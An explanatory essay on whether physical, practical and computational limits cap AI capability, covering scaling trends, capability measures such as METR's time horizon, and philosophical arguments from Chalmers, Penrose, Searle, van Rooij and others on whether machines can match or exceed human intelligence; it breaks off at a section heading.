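# Physical limits, materialism and the room left for AI to improve

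## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for about a decade, and researchers disagree about how much further it can go. The disagreement draws on philosophy, physics and economics. The philosophical part starts from materialism, the view that minds are wholly the product of physical processes. If a brain is a physical organ that thinks, then matter can think, and there is no obvious reason why only brains should be able to.

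Many people conclude from this that AI can improve well past the human level, since brains are physical and nothing suggests that they are the best possible thinkers. A participant in an online discussion, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, gives the usual reason for doubting that brains are the best possible, which is that humans evolved under conditions that favored other things over intelligence and so are probably nowhere near the limit. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as a typical person on most cognitive tasks.) Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, but they also think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems working together.

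The opposing claim also starts from physics. Computing, like thinking, is a physical process. It takes chips, electricity and time, and training takes data. Tim Dettmers, a research scientist at the AI institute Ai2, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that discussions of AGI and superintelligence neglect "the physical reality of computation". Superintelligence means a system far more capable than humans, including large groups of experts, on nearly all tasks. OODA Loop's digest of the same name says Dettmers concludes that AGI may never emerge. Others who stress physical constraints expect a milder outcome, in which progress flattens as efficiency gains run out and data and energy run short.

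These positions conflict less than they seem to. Human brains could be far from the best possible thinkers while today's chips are close to the best that silicon allows, because the first claim is about what some machine could do and the second is about what the machines people can build and pay for will do. Much of the confusion comes from the word "limit", which is used in at least four senses.

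### Four kinds of limit

A physical limit is a bound that the laws of nature set on any technology. For example, London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart, and light needs about 57 thousandths of a second to cover that distance, so no future cable along the Earth's surface will carry a phone call between them in less time.

A paradigm limit is a bound on one technology or method, which a different one might pass. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of engine, each with its own limit. Propellers improved until they could go no faster, jets replaced them and reached a limit too, and ramjets (engines that use the aircraft's own forward speed to compress the incoming air) reached theirs at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. An engineer who had studied only propellers could have calculated their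 top speed correctly and still badly underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly.

Cost, energy supply, manufacturing and time set practical limits. For example, no law of nature prevents a city from building an underground station on every street, and the tunnelling machines exist, but the city would run out of money before it finished.

The fourth kind, the task ceiling, is the best result that any agent, however intelligent, could get on a given task. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if both players make no mistakes, so even a superintelligence could not beat a child who has learned to play it perfectly.

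More than one of these can apply to the same case. Alexander attributes the airspeed record's survival partly to a practical limit, the lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better after ramjets. The physical limit played no part, since the speed of light is about 1.08 billion kilometres per hour, some 300,000 times the ramjet figure.

Genewein and colleagues list physical limits on AI, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. They add limits from logic, the difficulty of certain computations and incomplete knowledge of the world, and many of these act as task ceilings. They concede that we can't tell from the list whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Most obstacles that people raise to AI progress in the next few years are of the paradigm and practical kinds, such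 as a shortage of training text, the cost of chips and power, or some flaw in today's neural networks that more computing would not fix.

### How a modern model is made and used

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Today's leading systems are mostly transformers, a type of network suited to long sequences such as text. Their training begins with pretraining. A program feeds the network a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next fragment more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the network predicts text well, and it has had to learn a great deal about what the text describes to do so.

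Further stages of training turn this predictor into a useful assistant. The most important is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check a proof or run code. The method is poorly suited to choosing a promising research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

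When training ends, developers normally freeze the parameters. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computing power it takes is inference compute. More inference compute can improve a model's answers by letting it write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning first, produce many attempts and keep the best, or look things up and run programs along the way. So a developer who runs short of new text can still use more compute for reinforcement learning or inference, and a limit on one stage doesn't necessarily limit overall improvement.

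Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement, however, that the recipe will not reach AGI as it stands. They point to missing abilities such as continual learning, where a system keeps learning from experience after its release. Whether engineers can add these abilities one by one or need a different paradigm is an open question.

### Counting computing power

The unit of AI computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. Because the totals are so large, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

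A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. In a simple version, with C for compute,

error = E + a / C^b

where researchers estimate E, a and b from a series of training runs. E is the error that remains however large C becomes, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent b sets how fast the rest shrinks. If b were 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the compute would remove about 11 per cent of the error above E, and the next tenfold increase would remove about 11 per cent of what was left. Such formulas have predicted well over limited ranges, though Genewein and colleagues note cases in which simple ones broke down. Prediction error is also a different thing from capability, which means the tasks that a system completes and how reliably it completes them.

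Raw FLOPs leave out improvements in software. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, its owner is in the same position as someone with three times as many chips. Effective compute captures this by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors:

- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year.
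- Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of about 3 a year.

The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs. All three give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound. For algorithms, they also cite an estimate of sixfold a year. The table shows the effect over time of using 6 instead of 3, and what happens if spending stops growing.

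| Assumption | Growth per year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors as estimated | 11.25 times | about 1,400 times | about 32 billion times |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year instead of 3 | 22.5 times | about 11,000 times | about 33 trillion times |
| Spending stays flat | 4.5 times | about 90 times | about 3.4 million times |

Doubling one annual growth factor makes a twofold difference after one year and about a thousandfold difference after ten. None of the rows is a forecast, because each assumes that a trend holds for the whole period, which is in dispute. The last row shows that if spending stopped growing, which is a practical limit, effective compute would still grow, but much more slowly.

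### Two measures of capability

Effective compute measures the inputs to AI progress. Researchers mostly measure the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years before the best models score near the top. Two measures designed to avoid this problem appear throughout the debate about limits.

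METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The procedure, which METR sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, begins with skilled people doing the tasks against the clock. METR then runs the AI system on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

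p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k is the steepness of the fall. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the horizon does not cover all intellectual work. The people who set the times were new to each task, like a new employee, and someone familiar with the project would need less time. The 50 per cent success rate is an average over very uneven results. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

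Some doublings of the time horizon are easier for AI than others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

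The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale by using models that were tested on several of them. If the same models score well on one test and poorly on another, the second must be harder, and a chain of such comparisons links old, easy tests to new, difficult ones. The units are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the 20 points between those two models would correspond to about four doublings, or a factor of 16. The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. For example, developers can train models specifically to do well on them.

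Genewein and colleagues' list of costly feats by today's frontier AI includes translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and proving a result about the equations of fluid flow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports fast improvement that is getting harder to measure. But METR's staff did not find any AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that in real work AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with hours on benchmarks. Part of that gap exists because the benchmark times were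 set by slower people.

### Where the disagreement lies

Nobody in this debate seriously claims that AI can improve for ever. A finite planet has finite energy, and even Alexander, who is impatient with predictions of an early plateau, grants that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. But agreeing that a ceiling exists settles little, because the future would look very different depending on how high it is. In the online exchange about the singularity, the sceptic suggests that intelligence might go a thousand times beyond the human range or might level off at an IQ of 210.

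They are hard to tell apart from the early part of the curve. Suppose two sigmoids start at 1 and initially grow tenfold a year, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of a million. After one year they are at 9.9 and 10.0. After two years they are at 91 and 100, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. The difference becomes clear only in the third year, when they reach about 500 and 1,000. METR declines to fit a sigmoid to its own data because, with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the measurements produce very different ceilings.

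How far AI is from its physical limits also doesn't determine how fast it will approach them. Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective compute grows tenfold every year, capabilities could grow exponentially, or they could grow only linearly because each new gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. In the linear case, progress could feel slow for decades while every physical limit remained far away.

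Even people with unusually good access find the next obstacle to progress hard to identify. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. The finding covered only the following 12 months, and METR said it was not confident in the result. METR's view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

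## Does materialism imply that machines can match human intelligence?

The argument from materialism to machines as intelligent as people has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain produces human intelligence.
2. The brain is a physical system.
3. People could compute what the brain does, or reproduce it in an artefact in some other way.
4. So an artefact could match human intelligence.

A materialist accepts the first two premises. The third is a separate claim about computation and engineering, and most of the serious disagreement is about it. The argument supports the claim that no law of nature or logic forbids such an artefact much more strongly than the claim that anyone could build one in practice.

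### Chalmers's emulation argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a careful version of the argument based on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. His premises are that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we emulate it, there will be AI. He concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it.

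Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He argues that we will be able to emulate the brain because we can simulate small-scale physical processes as closely as we like, and because of the general progress of science. The last premise is nearly true by definition, since an emulation that behaved like a person would do what a person can do. Chalmers uses "before long" loosely, to mean within centuries.

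A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could be one. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that might prevent AI, his claim that AI will arrive unless there are defeaters would be true by definition.

He admits in a footnote that a shortage of resources is hard to classify. Suppose that emulating one brain took more electricity than the world could generate. We might say that people had the capacity but circumstances stopped them from using it, so the shortage is a defeater and the argument survives. Or we might say that they never had the capacity, so the second premise is false. There would be no AI either way, so the argument can't rule out such a practical limit.

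AI companies don't build their systems by copying brains, but Chalmers also offers an argument from evolution that doesn't require this. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. One objection is that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Our existence is poor evidence against that, since any species that asks the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rare such planets are.

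In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and he expected those to come from something like machine learning or artificial evolution more than from programmers writing an intelligent system by hand. His argument for going from human-level to much greater intelligence requires additional premises.

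### Dualists who accept the conclusion and a materialist who doesn't

Someone who rejects materialism can still accept that machines could match human intelligence. Dualists hold that some part of the mind, such as conscious experience, is not physical, but they may also think that everything a person says, writes or builds has physical causes in the brain. If that is right, an artefact with the same pattern of causes would say, write and build the same things, whether or not it had experiences. Chalmers himself has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness.

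The dualism that conflicts with the argument is the kind associated with Descartes, in which a nonphysical mind acts on the brain and changes what the body does. Even this kind doesn't defeat the argument by itself, because if the nonphysical mind acted in regular ways, a program might be able to imitate the regularities. The objector must also claim that nobody could imitate or recreate them. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for any of this, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled while we know so little about the brain and consciousness.

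Materialism does not guarantee that machines can match human intelligence. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose believes that the brain is a physical object, but that no computer can do everything it does because it relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate. A precise definition of "computable" helps clarify what he is denying.

### Are physical processes computable?

A process is computable if a computer with unlimited time and memory could work out its result to any desired precision by following a step-by-step procedure. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is not computable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Faster computers don't change this.

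The physical Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that every physical process is computable, is therefore a substantial claim about the world, and nobody has proved it. The main evidence for it is that physicists routinely calculate with the known laws, and that nobody has found a natural process that solves a problem like Turing's.

A physical process can be computable in principle but require too much computation to simulate in practice. Directly simulating 300 interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, means tracking 2^300 numbers. That is about 10^90, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Emulating the brain is realistic only if the brain's behaviour doesn't depend on this level of quantum detail.

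Penrose's reason for thinking that the brain does something non-computable comes from mathematics. The philosopher John Lucas made the argument in 1961, and Penrose later developed it. It uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. As long as F is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, F cannot prove G, and so G is true. Lucas and Penrose reason roughly as follows:

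1. Suppose that a computer could reproduce all of a human mathematician's reasoning. The results it could prove would then be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the computer can't prove G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the computer can't, and the supposition was false.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and the computer can prove that as well. To assert G itself, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to contain everything she could ever prove, so it would be immensely complicated, and she might not recognise it as a description of herself. People are also bad at judging consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a foundation for arithmetic before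 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Penrose has answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes and that what matters is what they could establish in principle, but few logicians have accepted this.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have ruled out only ordinary computers. Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism that uses unusual quantum processes, and engineers might learn to build devices that use them too. Chalmers gives a similar answer to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that the brain doesn't work by following rules about symbols. Dreyfus's argument was aimed at programs that do work that way, so it hardly applies to today's neural networks, which don't.

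### Searle's argument is about understanding

John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is perhaps the best-known argument against thinking machines. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other ones. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle concludes that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that running a program is never enough for understanding.

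Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese. Who is right doesn't affect what machines can do, because Searle assumes that the answers are perfect. If a machine without understanding designed a drug, the drug would still work. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone in his argument, and notes that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

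A related claim, that systems without understanding will sooner or later fail at tasks that need it, does bear on capability. If it is true, the failures should show up in tests. But Searle's argument doesn't support this prediction, since the man in the room never gives a wrong answer.

### Is the brain too complex to model?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that machines cannot match human behaviour at all. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport reconstructs and criticises their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). In his reconstruction, they argue that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the human brain in software, which in turn requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They claim that no such model is possible because the brain is a complex system.

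Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its behaviour depends on a long history, not just the last step or two, and averaging over many observations loses information that matters. A thrown ball is not complex in this sense, because its present position and speed are enough to predict its path. They argue that conversation is complex because what someone says next may depend on a joke from last year, so no body of text could be an adequate sample of conversation for training a machine. They add that an approximate model won't help, because its errors grow exponentially. They put AGI in the same class as a perpetual motion machine.

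Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse what cannot be done yet with what can never be done. Even if nobody now knows how to model complex systems well, it doesn't follow that nobody ever could. When Landgrebe and Smith go into detail, they often write of "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model. To show that no future mathematics will do better, they cite the opinions of eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. They have no proof comparable to Turing's, which showed that any solution to the halting problem would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport adds that a textbook on complex systems that they cite describes such systems as algorithmic.

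He also denies that AGI needs a perfect model. People drive cars, hold conversations and run businesses in a complex world with only a rough idea of how it works, and a machine could do the same. Engineers have always built things they couldn't fully analyse, such as steam engines.

The point about growing errors fails for a similar reason. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain on your street in two months, because tiny errors in its starting data grow too quickly, but it still produces realistic weather, with fronts, storms and seasons. Similarly, an emulation of a particular woman's brain might soon have different thoughts from hers and still think as well as she does. Landgrebe and Smith have a reasonable case that nobody will predict an individual mind exactly, but AGI doesn't require exact prediction.

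The claim about conversation has held up poorly. Landgrebe and Smith held that nobody could begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already did this, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. Later systems have gone far beyond conversation, also without emulating a brain. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of AI that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. These results do not prove that AGI is possible, but they count heavily against the premise that a machine must copy the brain to do difficult intellectual work.

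### From possible to buildable

A more technical challenge comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), who accept that human thinking may be a form of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they argue that an algorithm for human-like behaviour could exist but be impossible to find in practice. They claim to prove that learning such an algorithm from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing is enough.

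For a problem whose input is 100 bits long, a method that needs 100^3 steps takes a million steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. A method that needs 2^100 steps takes about 10^30, which would keep a machine doing a billion billion steps a second busy for some 40,000 years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its cube.

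van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has far better conditions than any real one. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it, and her data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

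Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The program must beat chance by a margin of ε(n), where n is the length in bits of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. For example, if there are two possible behaviours of which one is human-like, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n^2, a program that is right 50.01 per cent of the time is good enough. She also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

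The proof that she will fail uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label, and a guarantee that either some efficient program below a certain size always gets the label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

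Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could feed it the examples from the puzzle, run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best one beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if none did, you could conclude with high confidence that there was no perfect program. You would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result indicates is impossible, so she has no fast learning method.

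van Rooij and colleagues draw strong conclusions from this. They regard anything like a human mind as astronomically unlikely to come out of AI engineering in the next few decades, and they call present systems "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. Building the mind one ability at a time won't help either, they argue, because fitting the pieces together would be intractable.

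### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds that the task van Rooij and colleagues describe differs from the one in their proof. They describe learning from examples of human behaviour, but their proof requires Dr Ingenia's method to work on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that look nothing like human behaviour. The proof shows that every fast method fails on some source of data, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is such a source.

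He illustrates the gap with image recognition. You can replace "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, without changing any of the steps. The proof would then show that learning to label those pictures is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would even apply to the trivial task of sorting pictures into light and dark ones.

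Whether something is learnable depends on its structure. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. This problem is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves only two of the values. Human behaviour has a lot of structure too. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow grammar, and the things people see have regular shapes. A cryptographic hash function would be an unlearnable source, because it scrambles data so thoroughly that nobody can practically work backwards from the result.

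A defender of the proof might answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that scramble data, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out such algorithms in their heads. They use pen and paper, and if the training data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret encryption key, no learner can predict the result, but that isn't an interesting fact about intelligence.

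Children are further evidence against the strong conclusion. They learn to behave like humans from a modest number of examples, so if materialism is true, at least one kind of physical system can do so. Children do have an advantage, because evolution has shaped their brains to notice some patterns more readily than others. Machine learning researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias, and the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had one that suited images. Guerzhoy concedes that researchers may never find the right biases for AGI. He claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable.

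Even if someone repaired the proof, its definition of success would limit what it could show about capability. Dr Ingenia's program has to do what a human might do, so a brilliant chess move that no human would ever consider would count as an error. A machine could therefore fail at being human-like because it was better than people. The best chess programs have outplayed every human for years without playing like humans.

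The theorem also doesn't give a date or a level at which progress must stop. It describes what happens as situations grow longer without limit. Van Rooij and colleagues believe that situations of human complexity are already long enough to be out of reach, but that judgement goes beyond the theorem. They also expected the performance of AI systems not to scale up, but it has scaled up considerably since their paper appeared in September 2024, at least on tasks that a computer can score. They could fairly reply that such tasks don't test whether a system is human-like.

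So these objections don't refute the materialist argument, though its conclusion is modest. Human intelligence exists in a physical object, and nobody has found a law of nature or a theorem that prevents people from reproducing its abilities in another. That would remain true even if the first such machine cost more than the world could afford or took 300 years to build. It would also remain true if machines could never do better than people, because a perfect emulation of a brain would be exactly as intelligent as the original.

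## Is human intelligence close to a ceiling?

If the human brain were close to the best possible thinker, an AI that matched people would have little room left to improve. The main reason to doubt that the brain is close to this limit is that it evolved under constraints that computers don't share.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, although it makes up only about 2 per cent of the body's weight. Our ancestors often went hungry, so a brain that needed more food was a serious disadvantage unless it also helped to find more. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Engineers face neither constraint and can build a 100-megawatt data centre, which uses as much power as five million brains. Even if the brain used close to the least energy that physics allows for its computations, that wouldn't mean its intelligence was close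 to a ceiling.

Evolution is also a limited design process. It keeps small random changes that help an animal reproduce, so it produces designs that are good enough and rarely reaches a better one if the steps towards it are worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that no animal evolved steel bones or wheels, though engineers use both steel and wheels. Evolution has also had little time to improve the abilities that matter most for science. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), evolution has been improving vision for hundreds of millions of years but specifically human thinking for only hundreds of thousands.

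People differ widely in ability even though their brains have the same basic design. Yudkowsky explains why the design must be nearly the same in everyone. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to build on. So the mathematician John von Neumann can't have had a fundamentally different kind of brain. If small differences between brains can produce ability like his, larger differences might produce much greater ability.

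That inference isn't certain. Perhaps von Neumann had fewer harmful mutations than most people, and his brain was about the best that the human design allows. But this would be a limit on one design, like the top speed of propeller aircraft. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees would have had no reason to predict that a related species, with a brain about three times as large, would walk on the Moon.

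### Neurons and electronics

Brains are made of slow parts. A neuron rarely fires more than about 200 times a second, and most fire far less often. An ordinary processor runs at about 3 billion cycles a second, which is 15 million times as many. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, and many fibres in the brain manage only about 1. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres per second, so it could cover 250 kilometres in the time a signal takes to cross a 15-centimetre brain along the fastest nerve fibres.

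This doesn't mean that computers think 15 million times faster than people. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using about 86 billion neurons at once. A person can recognise a face in about half a second, which leaves time for at most 100 firings in a row, so most of the work must happen in parallel. A large language model, meanwhile, needs billions of operations to write each word. A model that writes 75 words a second is only 30 times as fast as someone speaking at 150 words a minute.

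The comparison also doesn't show which system thinks better, since processors were already millions of times faster than neurons when no computer could hold a conversation. It does suggest that the brain's slowness comes from its living cells rather than from thinking itself. A machine that used the brain's methods with faster parts could have the same thoughts in less time.

### Speed, numbers and quality

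Thinking faster is only one way to be more intelligent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything that a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better.

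A thousand chimpanzees working together would not invent calculus, and neither would one chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster. A quality superintelligence would be ahead of people the way people are ahead of chimpanzees.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones, and all six grow with computing power. Most of them fit one of Bostrom's forms better than the others, though Genewein and colleagues don't sort them that way.

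| Advantage | What it allows | Form it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds | Speed |
| Processing speed | Reasoning faster, or along many lines at once | Speed, and collective if the lines run in parallel |
| Memory | Keeping thousands of pages in view and memorising much of the internet | Quality, possibly |
| Moving between computers | Switching to a faster or more economical machine without learning everything again | Speed |
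| Exact copying | Turning one trained expert into thousands, or restoring one from a backup | Collective |
| Sharing experience | Letting every copy learn from what one copy did | Collective |

The gap is especially large in input and output. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put human information throughput at about 10 bits a second, equivalent to choosing among roughly a thousand equally likely options every second. Human senses collect at least a billion bits a second, and they say nobody has explained the difference. But the bottleneck may have benefits. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little, and that machines without this restriction may not learn to. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but it is unclear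 whether that is enough.

Faster thinking doesn't speed up work by the same factor, because thinking is only part of most work. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and guesses that progress might speed up only 50 times because their experiments would still take computer time. Even at that rate, they would do half a century of research in a year.

Adding more minds also has diminishing returns. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single internet game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in a forum with help from four strong young players. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information. Copies of an AI could exchange much more, but identical copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Sharing experience has limits too. Genewein and colleagues note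 that a learner who watches a recording of another agent's decisions can miss what it needs to know about cause and effect.

A system no better than a good human scientist in quality could still achieve far more than one scientist if it ran 50 times as fast in 10,000 copies. AI capability could therefore surpass the human level even if quality had a ceiling there. This is partly why Genewein and colleagues include collectives of AI systems when they consider superintelligence. They also compare AI with human collectives. Their informal standard for superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

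### Chalmers's extension premise

Chalmers argues that AI would go beyond the human level in quality too. His extension premise is that if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, unless a defeater prevents it. By "soon" he means within decades. He supports the premise in three steps:

1. If there is human-level AI, people will have made it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
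2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce AI that is more intelligent than people.

The last two steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Some ways of making intelligent beings are clearly not extendible. Sexual reproduction is the standard way to produce human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers points out, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain has the same problem, since even a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original.

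Brain emulation could still help indirectly. Engineers could run an emulated brain on faster hardware, make thousands of copies, or change it and observe the effects, which they can't easily do with a living brain. But running it faster wouldn't count as extending the method, since Chalmers does not treat speed alone as an increase in intelligence. The engineers would need to find changes that made the emulated brain think better.

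Machine learning looks more extendible because developers can improve the learning method or train for longer, and they have repeatedly done both. However, a method might stop improving at the human level, for example if it could only imitate the people who wrote its training text. Reinforcement learning offers a way past this limit because it rewards results, including ones no person has achieved. Whether a method can be extended "easily", as in the definition, also depends on cost, since an extension might be possible in principle but unaffordable.

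Chalmers thinks it is not very plausible that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that there is no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. Bostrom gives a good reason to agree. Humans started building a technological civilisation almost as soon as they were intelligent enough to, so we are probably near the minimum intelligence needed for that. It would be a coincidence if the minimum were also close to the maximum.

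### Are people already universal?

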